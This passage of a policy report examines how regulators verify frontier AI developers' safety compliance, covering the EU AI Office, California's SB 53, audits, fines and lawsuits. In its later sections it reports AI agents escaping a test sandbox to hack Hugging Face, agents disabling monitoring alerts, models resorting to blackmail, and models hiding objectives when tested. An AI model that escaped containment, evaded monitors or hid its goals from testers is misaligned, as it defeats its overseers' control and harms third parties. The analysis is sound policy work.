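Not every open release is reckless. Researchers can study an open model's inner workings without the company's permission, and AISI's transparency team relies on such access. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models that matched it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how cheaper, customisable Chinese models have created competition for OpenAI and Anthropic.

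By August 2026, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Anthropic and Nvidia also oppose a general ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, but Anthropic competes with those models, so self-interest doesn't fully explain the opposition.

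Open models can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

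The argument for a higher standard is that a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability that its developer's tests missed, and that such a model has a 1% chance each month of causing a catastrophe. If Alder keeps its model on its own computers and fixes the problem after two months, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 0.2%. If Birch publishes the weights and people use the model for three years, the chance is about 3%. To get back to 0.2%, Birch would need tests that reduced the chance of a missed danger from 10% to about 0.7%. If better defences removed the danger after six months, Birch's figure would fall to about 0.6%, still three times Alder's.

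*Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when to release an advanced model openly and proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Under such a scheme, Birch might first offer Heron only through its own website, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them if no serious danger emerged at either stage. Birch would lose some customers during a six-month delay, but it could still fix any problems it found.

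Stricter rules do less good when users can already download an equally capable open model, so it makes sense to apply the higher standard only to a model that would be more dangerous than any open model already available. Most publishers would not have to meet it. It would also help keep closed models secure, because the Code excuses a company from securing a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. But publishers could advance in small steps, each looking harmless compared with the last, so regulators would also need a fixed limit.

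American legislators would also face constitutional questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they are.

The practical objection to strict American or European rules is that they might send users to Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Subsidising good open models could attract legitimate users, but someone who wants help with a weapon would still choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

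China could do more about that model than anyone else, because it has direct authority over most of the leading publishers. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the Chinese government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

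## Whether regulators can check compliance

Legal authority over a developer does little good if officials can't tell whether the developer is obeying. In the earlier example, a company saved $40 million a year by skipping precautions, and the penalty needed to deter it fell by half when its chance of getting caught rose from one in four to one in two. That chance depends on what officials are trying to find out. They can visit a company's website to confirm that it published a document. To learn whether the company followed the document, they need access to its records and staff. To judge whether its model is safe enough, they need access to the model and a standard to measure it against.

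### A document, a practice and a model

Alder promised that outside experts would spend eight weeks trying to break the safeguards of every new model, and they did so for five of its six models. Anyone can check that Alder published its framework, but only someone who had seen the testers' contract or the dates in their logs would know that the remaining model got six weeks. An auditor with time to examine two of the six models, chosen at random, would have a one-in-three chance of picking that one.

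An auditor who found the breach still wouldn't know whether the sixth model was dangerous, because it might be safe after six weeks of testing. Birch, which promised only "testing appropriate to the model", could keep its promise and release a much more dangerous model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework and how the company applies it are good enough for the risks.

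| Question | Evidence | Access needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish the document? | The document and its date | A public website | Some reports are confidential |
| Did the company do what it said? | Contracts, test logs, internal messages, interviews | Company records and staff | Vague promises and missing records |
| Is the model safe enough? | Independent tests and examination of the model's inner workings | The model, sometimes including its weights | No agreed standard, and tests can miss hidden behaviour |

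Confidential reports make even the simplest check harder. If Birch has never reported a serious incident to the state, officials can't tell whether it had none, failed to notice one or hid one. Even an honest company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, mentions AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

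### The AI Office's powers and staff

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers to check a developer. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph explains how they escalate. Suppose the office suspects that Birch barely tested its latest model.

1. The office asks for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require technical documents, a summary of the training data and the model report. Birch risks a fine if it doesn't answer or gives an incomplete or misleading answer.
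2. The office evaluates the model. Article 92 allows this if the information is insufficient or if the office's Scientific Panel issues an alert about a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with Birch about its internal tests and safeguards.
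3. The office requires changes. Under Article 93, it can tell Birch to meet its duties, reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Birch offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

Source code could help officials check whether Birch follows its framework, for example by showing whether the monitoring software Birch describes exists and what it is designed to detect. Officials would learn much less from the code about how the model will behave, because that depends mostly on the weights. The phrase "other technical means" may also cover the weights and the model's internal activity, which would give officials more information.

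Birch could also refuse to provide information or access. Article 101 of the act sets the same maximum fine for this as for breaking the main rules, so a company hiding a serious breach can't count on a smaller fine by refusing. The office could still pursue the breach with evidence from another source, such as a former employee.

Staffing may limit regulators more than their legal powers do. In a reply to the European Parliament, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that a member had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules. If the Code's safety chapter covers fifteen companies, the upper end of its chairs' estimate, the unit has about three people per company.

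Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people combined, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Not all of the resulting 111 or so staff would work on the most advanced models. The office also enforces the new labelling rules for chatbots whose makers built the underlying model. Virkkunen's reply covered staff but not money, but Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found both the projected staffing and budget inadequate.

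Outside experts make up part of the shortfall. The European Commission has set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had held its first meeting by August 2026. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. That post took a long time to fill, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* described an earlier period when the office had neither a scientific adviser nor a head of its safety unit. The panel's part-time experts can help design an evaluation, but running it still takes someone weeks.

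### What the American states can see

Under California's SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports, and only the Attorney General can take a company to court (McGuireWoods, 2025). Cal OES receives both incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use through a portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

Incident reports can be very short. According to the statutory text at Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Officials could learn from this that something went wrong, but they would need much more information to tell whether the company had followed its framework.

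Many incidents never reach the portal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the state concluded that the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Nobody had to report the break-in, even though the reports were supposed to give officials this kind of warning.

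California's SB 53 gives regulators no routine power to enter a laboratory or test a model. The state's Attorney General can generally subpoena documents when investigating a possible breach of state law, but must first decide what to investigate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That seems right for promises about a company's internal practices, though anyone can check whether a company has published its safety framework online.

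It's hard to say how many Californian officials do this work. California Senate budget papers list 1,914 positions and $3 billion for Cal OES in the governor's proposed budget for 2026–27. But those totals also cover earthquakes, emergency communications and large grant programmes, so they don't show how many people read reports on AI.

When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to file disclosure statements. These will give the office in the Department of Financial Services a list of companies that should be sending it reports, so it can notice if one of them doesn't. If the office used its rule-making power to ask for test dates and staff hours, it could also compare Birch with Alder without visiting either.

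Illinois will rely on outside auditors starting in 2028. They will see unredacted records that officials elsewhere might have to demand in an investigation, and the companies will pay for the audits. The state therefore needs fewer experts of its own, but it has to trust the auditors to investigate thoroughly and report what they find.

### California's plans for outside verifiers

California has begun to create a similar profession. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. His executive order sets a deadline of 1 May 2027 to publish the verifiers' application rules and criteria, and 1 December 2027 for the auditor law's first requirements. For now, SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to hire a verifier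 or an auditor.

In *Trust but Verify*, published that November, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also argue that early choices about which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports will shape the system for years. The recommendation on incidents looks especially urgent after the Hugging Face break-in, and California could act on it without waiting for a new profession of verifiers.

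The state's own advisers went further eight days later. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises a report from the Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and Cal OES. The report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and that independent organisations test models during training, development and deployment. It also recommends wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

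Under that plan, officials could compare a model with a public standard instead of the developer's own. This would help most with Birch, whose framework contains almost nothing to check. The legislature and Newsom's successor will decide whether to adopt these recommendations.

### How an outsider checks a promise

Homewood and colleagues describe several ways to review a company's compliance. The simplest is to compare the company's conduct with the wording of its framework. A more thorough reviewer first turns each promise into specific checks. For Alder's promise, the checks might be a signed contract for every model, at least eight weeks between the testers' first and last sessions, and evidence that the testers had the access they asked for. A reviewer could also rate how well developed each of the company's safety processes is.

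| Part of the review | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and subject specialists |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice and technical systems |
| Method | Framework as written | Short list of checks | Full list of checks |
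| Disclosure | Say that a review took place | Publish the overall result | Publish a summary report |
| After a failure | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until the company complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A minimalist review would miss Alder's breach because the company's policies and organisation chart would look the same whether the testers had stayed six weeks or eight. Illinois's auditors should have a better chance of catching it, since they can see the company's records. Illinois also requires more public disclosure than the comprehensive version, which requires only a summary. But a yearly audit can come many months after a release, when customers already have the model.

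It is hard to find one firm that can do all of this. The Big Four accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its rules and how to handle confidential documents, but Homewood and colleagues rate these firms' AI expertise as low. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know advanced models well but, as of May 2025, had no experience with compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the two, though this would require extra contracts and create some confusion about who is responsible for the result.

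Pairing them also creates a problem with independence. Homewood and colleagues advise a company to choose a reviewer that doesn't sell it other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. But the firms that understand frontier models best have often gained that knowledge by evaluating models for the same companies. An auditor could also follow Illinois's rules against financial ties and still hope that the client hires it again next year.

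An auditor's hope of being rehired matters more in a small market. If only five developers need audits, an auditor that loses one of them loses a fifth of its possible clients. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for standards for independent evaluators. Having officials assign the auditors would address the problem more directly, because an auditor would not lose work by being strict with a client.

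Because the pool of experts is small, people also move between the roles. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Cal OES, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI. Moves like these bring knowledge into government but make it harder to find a reviewer with no past or likely future ties to a developer.

Reviews carry some security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and a leak of model weights could be far worse than an ordinary data breach. Companies can limit the risk by recording every file a reviewer opens and by showing the most sensitive material only in a secure room. These precautions are reasonable, but a company could also use them to slow an auditor down.

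### What tests can't establish

An auditor with complete records can find out what a company did, but may not be able to tell whether its model is safe. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour can't establish that it has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same results as a model without one.

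Suppose one in ten advanced models has a hidden tendency to sabotage safety work, and a test exposes it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If a model passes, the chance that it has the tendency falls from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose a model with the tendency recognises the test 95% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test then exposes only 4% of such models, and a pass lowers the chance from 10% to 9.6%. A company could truthfully report the same clean result in both cases.

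Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several leading developers resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with their employer's, and in which models could tell tests from real use. They add that AI agents make testing harder still because an agent can work for a long time, use many tools and share a task with other agents. Small errors can build up, and it may be unclear which agent caused the harm.

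They accept that ordinary tests are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, or to measure bias. If a tester asks Birch's chatbot for help with a virus and gets it, nobody needs to look inside the model. Their argument applies when a company wants to prove that something is absent.

Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access that outside verifiers seem to need for a law's evidence and the access they have. They think better access could close the gap under the AI Act, but that current tools can't close the gap under SB 53. Their judgment of SB 53 is somewhat harsh. The law requires a developer to publish its assessments and follow its framework, and an auditor can check both. It doesn't require the developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. But the criticism applies fully to anyone who concludes from a published assessment that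 the model is safe.

They propose that laws limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry and that developers give outside evaluators access to evidence from inside their models. One way to get such evidence is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool for finding a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

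If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, a probe that good would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so people would still have a lot of checking to do. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for examining a model's inner workings are too immature to close the gap alone. Still, officials who could compare a model's behaviour with its internal activity would have two chances to catch a problem instead of one. Of the regulators discussed here, the AI Office has the clearest power to ask for access to that internal activity.

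### Employees as witnesses

Employees can tell officials things that never appear in a company's records, such as a manager's decision to stop a test early. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Employees can also suggest which records to ask for, and this could save a small office months.

California could have made more use of this source. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 made fewer people eligible for protection. A California Legislature analysis lists the "removal of contractors" as one of these changes. If Birch paid an outside firm to run its two days of tests, the people who knew most about the tests would have no protection under the act.

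By August 2026, the AI Office had launched a whistleblower tool for anyone working with a model provider, and it promises to treat reports confidentially. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for such a channel. Another channel takes reports from companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may notice that a new version refuses fewer dangerous requests, and the developer doesn't pay their staff.

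People still have strong reasons to keep quiet. They may fear their managers or colleagues, worry about a confidentiality agreement or expect nothing to change. An employee who owns shares in the company could also lose a lot of money if a report delays a launch. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear advice on what confidentiality agreements allow. These measures would help more at Alder than at Birch. If Alder has 80 people working on safety and Birch has only two, Birch's managers could more easily guess who made a complaint.

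### Checking the least careful developer

Compliance tends to be harder to check at a careless company. Birch has few test logs, few safety staff who might speak up, and few outside testers who could report what they saw. Its promise of "appropriate" testing gives an auditor nothing specific to compare with its conduct. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer may have to report that there is too little information to determine compliance. Alder keeps good records, so an auditor can easily find its one breach.

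But some dangers at a careless company are easier to find. If Birch has hardly trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, a competent outsider might discover this by testing the public chatbot for an afternoon, without any of Birch's records. A serious failure in a test is strong evidence that a model is dangerous, though a pass is much weaker evidence that it's safe. Officials with little time could therefore test the models first and turn to the paperwork later. However, outsiders can't test a model that Birch uses only internally unless Birch cooperates or they have a legal power such as Article 92.

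Officials can also treat missing records as a breach if the law requires the company to keep them. If New York had kept the record-keeping duty it dropped from the RAISE Act, an official who found records missing at Birch could have pursued a breach.

The AI Office will also have to choose which companies to examine most closely. According to Christoph, the Commission's guidelines say it will place more trust in companies that signed the Code and send more information requests to those that didn't. This rewards signing, but signing is a poor measure of how careful a company is. xAI signed the safety chapter despite its low score for treating risks, while Meta, which scored higher, didn't.

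Suppose the office can examine three of fifteen companies thoroughly each year. If it picks them at random, Birch has a 20% chance of being examined. If it instead picks at random from the five companies with the least detailed test reports and the vaguest thresholds, and Birch is one of the five, the chance rises to 60%. This method would also give Birch a reason to write down more of what it does, because a report with little detail would make an inspection more likely.

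## What a breach costs, and the first cases

Catching a careless company does little good if the penalty is smaller than what the company saved. A developer that cares only about money will comply when

q × F > S

Here q is the chance that the developer has to pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and S is what the developer saves by not complying. If it saves $40 million a year, as in the earlier example, and has a one-in-four chance of paying, F has to be more than $160 million.

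### Fines at two sizes of company

The table applies the maximum fines under SB 53 and the AI Act to two companies, one with revenue of just over $500 million and one with $10 billion. The first is about the smallest company that California can fine under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation under SB 53, and €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act. The calculations use an assumed exchange rate of $1.15 per euro and an assumed one-in-four chance that the company pays the fine.

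| Law | Revenue | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Largest saving the fine outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $250,000 |
| SB 53 | $10 billion | $1 million | 0.01% | $250,000 |
| AI Act | $500 million | About $17 million | About 3.5% | About $4.3 million |
| AI Act | $10 billion | $300 million | 3% | $75 million |

The larger company takes in $1 million in less than an hour and $300 million in about eleven days. If it can save $40 million by breaking SB 53, one fine won't deter it, even if it is certain to pay. Under the AI Act, it should comply once the chance of paying the maximum is above about 13%. The smaller company's fine is less than $40 million, but it would probably save less too. If it saved only $2 million, a 12% chance of paying would be enough to make complying worthwhile.

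SB 53's fine works better for paperwork than for testing. If a risk report costs $100,000 to prepare and anyone can see that it's missing, a $1 million fine is enough to make a company file it. The same fine is far too little to make a company pay for months of testing it would rather skip.

A developer is also less likely to pay a fine than to be caught, because officials have to notice the breach, decide to sue and then persuade a judge. If each of these three steps has a one-in-two chance of success, q is one in eight, and the fine needed to outweigh $40 million rises to $320 million.

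### Other costs of a breach

If Birch broke a promise about each of six models, California could seek up to $6 million in fines. But with a one-in-four chance of paying, it would take more than 160 violations for the expected fines to outweigh a $40 million saving. SB 53's penalty clause doesn't explain how to count violations, so a lot may depend on the first court to decide. If that court counted every day of non-compliance separately, a year could cost as much as $365 million. New York raises its maximum fine from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

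An order to withdraw a model could cost more than most of these fines. If the company with $10 billion in revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU, losing that market for a month would cost it about $167 million in sales. But the Commission has described withdrawal as a measure for extreme cases, so a company might reasonably consider it unlikely.

Damage to a company's reputation doesn't require any official to act. If a company with $10 billion in annual sales lost 1% of them after a scandal, that would be $100 million a year, a hundred times SB 53's maximum fine. Customers who don't mind weak precautions against misuse by strangers might still leave a developer whose own AI agents break into other companies' computers.

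A company becomes liable only if an accident happens, whether or not officials have noticed a breach. Suppose that skipping precautions saves a company $40 million a year but raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point a year, and that the victims would win everything the company owns. A company with $50 billion to lose would expect to lose an average of $500 million a year by skipping them, far more than it saves. A start-up with $1 billion to lose would expect to lose only $10 million, so it would skip the precautions. If the catastrophe did $1 trillion of damage, the total expected harm would be $10 billion a year, and even the richer company would bear only 5% of it.

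The managers also have to believe in the extra risk. If they think it is a hundredth of a percentage point, the richer company expects to lose only $5 million and skips the precautions too.

Compulsory insurance could help at the start, because insurers would have a reason to charge careless developers more. But insurers may not be able to cover losses this large. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a November 2026 stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to insure against a catastrophic AI incident.

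### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

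OpenAI replied that the model hadn't triggered the requirement. It described the framework's wording as "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It had set out this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

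Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

The point about timing seems right. When a company explains what its rule means in the same week it releases the model in question, outsiders can't tell whether it always meant that or chose the interpretation that suits it. A judge might still find OpenAI's reading reasonable, and then there would be no violation.

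This breach, if it was one, was very easy to detect because anyone could compare two public documents. It was less clear what would happen next. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Even if the state had sued and won, OpenAI would have owed at most $1 million for a single violation, and it could have avoided the same dispute over its next model by rewriting the sentence.

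Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. About 700 AI agents got out and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later.

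The damage was limited. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. But OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents without noticing, which is close to one of the dangers SB 53 was written to address.

SB 53 still didn't cover the break-in, mainly because nobody was hurt. Officials might have tried the act's exception for models that deceive their developers. That exception doesn't apply to tests designed to bring out deception, but officials could have argued that a hacking test isn't such a test and that the agents had misled OpenAI. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, called the narrower law a mistake.

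OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, so the change would have bound competitors with the same problem. OpenAI now had to pay for better monitoring anyway, and a legal duty would make its rivals pay for it too.

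The proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but the monitoring duty wouldn't clearly have covered agents that attacked only OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI isn't a third party. According to California's later lawsuit, the agents also attacked OpenAI's systems and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month and sued the company on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the opening pages, which summarise the case, mention SB 53, the state's new frontier AI law. SB 53 could still come in indirectly,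 because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other laws.

Bonta's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, deliberately removed safeguards while experimenting on them, and missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give details of the rest.

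OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI can contest the allegations in court.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

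The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for one violation. If it counted each of 100,000 customers who had read a misleading statement about safety, the penalty would be $500 million. Courts sometimes count this way. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, based on the number of misleading communications the company had made about pelvic mesh implants.

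The nuisance claim concerns the danger to everyone who relies on internet-connected computers. To get an order on this ground, Bonta will probably have to convince the court that the danger continues, and OpenAI can point to its new safeguards in response. He has some recent evidence from OpenAI itself. In October, the company reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

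### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office's requests for information in August 2026 are several steps away from a fine under the AI Act. European officials had already used an older law, the Digital Services Act, against a less careful developer's product. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation of the social network X under that law in January 2026, because xAI's Grok had produced sexualised images of people and possibly of children. The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, and its maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the AI Act's. But it would be of little use against a dangerous model that a company kept for internal research.

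### Why OpenAI and not a less careful company

California's first big case over a loss of control was against OpenAI, even though OpenAI had the second-highest score when Stelling and colleagues rated twelve safety frameworks. A simple explanation is that the ratings assessed documents, while the lawsuit concerns OpenAI's conduct. A company can have a better framework than its competitors and still run a badly secured test. OpenAI's models are also among the most capable, which makes the same mistake more dangerous than it would be at a company with weaker models.

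Lawsuits are also a poor guide to which company is the least careful, because they depend on what officials find out. Suppose Alder has five serious incidents in a year, notices four and publishes all four. Birch has 20, notices two and publishes one. Alder would look four times as dangerous as Birch to anyone counting public incidents, when the reverse is true. In OpenAI's case, the victim noticed the attack, was well known and could explain what had happened. An attack on a small foreign company might never have become public.

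A company that makes specific promises is also easier to sue. Much of Bonta's case rests on the difference between what OpenAI said about its testing and what it did. Birch, which has promised only "appropriate" testing, has said very little that a court could call misleading. Bonta's office also had an unusual history with OpenAI, which began as a charity. In 2025, the office negotiated over OpenAI's restructuring plan and secured concessions, including that safety would be a priority, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

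The suit could therefore discourage companies from publishing incidents. If the developers that publish the most incidents are the ones that end up in court, their lawyers will advise them to publish fewer. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce this problem, because staying silent would also break the law.

### Whether general law already sets a minimum

Other states besides California have sued OpenAI under general law. Florida sued the company and Altman on 1 June 2026 for deceptive practices, negligence, public nuisance and other wrongs, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At least eight states had sued by November. Those cases are about harm to ChatGPT's users, such as encouragement of suicide, not about agents that escape during testing. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI,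 according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

General law has a much wider scope than the frontier laws. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so it covers the start-up with $50 million in revenue that California can't fine under SB 53. It applies to unreleased models. A court can also order a company to change what it does, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines.

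The main weakness of public nuisance law as a minimum standard is that nobody knows exactly what it requires. A company can read SB 53 to find out what it has to publish, but it can't look up how secure a sandbox must be to avoid being a public nuisance, and it may have to wait years for a court to decide. The ban on unreasonably risky releases in New York's original bill had the same problem.

General law also tends to apply only after something has gone wrong. If Birch saves $40 million a year by skipping precautions and expects a 5% yearly chance of an incident serious enough to bring a lawsuit, the lawsuit has to cost it more than $800 million to change its behaviour. A lawsuit that large might eventually prevent a second Hugging Face attack, since society survived the first, but it would be no use after a catastrophe that nobody survived.

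Private groups have tried to use the Unfair Competition Law before a catastrophe occurs. On 12 November 2026, four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Besides the attack on Hugging Face, their complaint lists other incidents, including a false report to Philadelphia's police and access to an Australian government health database. Unlike Bonta, the groups are private plaintiffs, who must have lost money or property to sue under this law. Their request is also closer to a ban than a minimum standard, and a judge may hesitate to stop a whole industry without a decision by the legislature.

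Bonta's suit is more likely to produce specific safety requirements, through a judgment or a settlement. For example, OpenAI might have to keep its test systems off the internet and have someone watch its agents at all hours. Other developers would probably read the terms carefully, but the order would bind only OpenAI. Birch wouldn't have to meet the same standard until somebody sued it too, or until the legislature made the terms part of SB 53.

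## Whether the weakest developers improved, according to independent ratings

A law can change what companies do before anyone goes to court. If SB 53 and the AI Act have started to work, the companies with the worst safety practices should be improving, including those no official has investigated.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, has graded the main developers several times and blamed low grades on weak regulation. In the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute linked the widening gap between careful and careless companies to the lack of a "common regulatory floor". Its president, Max Tegmark, gave a similar explanation that December, according to Fortune (2025). If he is right, the lowest grades should rise once laws apply.

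### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts can test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

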